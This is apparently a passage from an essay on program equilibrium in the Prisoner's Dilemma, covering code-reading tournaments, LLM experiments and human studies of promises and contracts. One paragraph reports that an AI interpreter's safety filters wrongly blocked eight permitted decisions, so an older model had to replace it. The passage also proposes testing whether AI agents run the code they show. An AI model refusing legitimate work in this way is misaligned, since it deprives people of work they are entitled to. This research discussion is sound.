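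Tewolde and colleagues left games with readable source code for future work. Their mediator results are still relevant, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma a suitable mediator gives players the same payoff table as a choice among CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot. In that game and one other, the models proposed mediators that made delegating an equilibrium 80 to 89% of the time. So most of the models could find the kind of conditional rule that CliqueBot uses, and they could rely on it because the experimenters' software carried it out.

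### What if the players could show false code?

The organisers of the two tournaments ran the programs they had received. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did the same, and they list perfect transparency among their study's limitations. Glass's model computes each decision from the published document, so a player cannot depart from it. None of these studies tests the uncertified game.

Before the 2013 tournament's deadline, an entrant called wubbles announced a program that would cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, but then submitted one that defected against exactly those opponents. The other programs read the real code, so the false announcement could only mislead authors who were still writing theirs. The announcement was cheap talk, and it failed Farrell and Rabin's self-signaling test because wubbles could gain from being believed even though the announcement was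 false.

Participants also suspected that selbram's program, which defected in every real match, sometimes cooperated when another program simulated it. If so, a program that relied on such a simulation would have wrongly expected cooperation, even though the code it had received was genuine.

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, an agent writing a new program could see only the opponent's previous one, which the opponent was replacing at the same time. The finished program received the opponent's current code when it ran, but most programs made little use of it. The agents were therefore mainly responding to code that might no longer be in use.

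Glass chose Claude Fable 5 as his interpreter, but its safety filters wrongly blocked eight of its decisions, all involving Chivalry's document, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, made them instead. Glass marks these cases in his data. Otherwise, a player who had agreed to be judged by one model would have had no way of knowing that another had replaced it.

A simple, direct test would have each entrant submit two files, one for the opponent to read and one to run. According to the collapse proof, players who care only about their points will defect whatever they read. The models in *CoopEval* already defect in one-shot games without messages. Letting them show each other code would reveal whether they trust code that nobody has certified, and whether they run the program they showed.

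### Promises and contracts between people

Experimenters have studied a similar question with people, who can make promises instead of showing code. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) combines the results of experiments from 1958 to 1992. When people could talk before playing a dilemma once, they cooperated about 45 percentage points more often on average, although nothing they said was binding.

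*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) examines promises that can be broken without clear detection. Player A first decides whether to trust player B. If A does, B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 five times out of six. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B kept the $14 or the roll was unlucky. Without messages, 44% of the B players rolled, compared with 67% when B could first send A a message.

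Binding agreements give people a different reason to cooperate. In *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), James Andreoni and Hal Varian let each player offer to pay the other for cooperating, and the experimenters enforced the offers. With the payoffs used here, an offer of slightly more than 1 makes cooperation the other player's best action. If both players make this offer, both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. A player who offered nothing would face a defector and get about 0, so making the offer is worthwhile. In the experiment, cooperation rose from about a quarter of choices to about half.

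Whether contracts lead to cooperation can depend on their form. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that players will not cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can commit to any kind of side payment without the other's consent. In their own experiment, a contract took effect only if the players accepted it.

Andreoni and Varian's contracts raised cooperation by less than talking did in Sally's average, but the experiments differ too much to show that promises work better. The important difference is that an enforced payment gives even a player who cares only about money a reason to cooperate, while an unenforced promise works only with people who also care about something else, such as keeping their word or not disappointing the other player.

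The proof that uncertified code leads to mutual defection assumes that the numbers in the table include everything the players care about, but an experimenter controls only the money. Promise-keeping therefore does not refute the proof. Many people also cooperate in one-shot dilemmas without talking at all, although defecting always earns them more. This shows that their real payoffs differ from the ones in the table, so it doesn't refute the argument from dominance either.

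As with the penalty for running false code, Row has no reason to break a promise if doing so feels at least as bad as losing 1, however many others break theirs. But Row could also make no promise, defect and get 0, assuming Column would then defect too. If a share *s* of the people who promise to cooperate keep their word, Row averages 3*s* − 1 by promising and cooperating, so promising is worthwhile only if *s* is at least one third.
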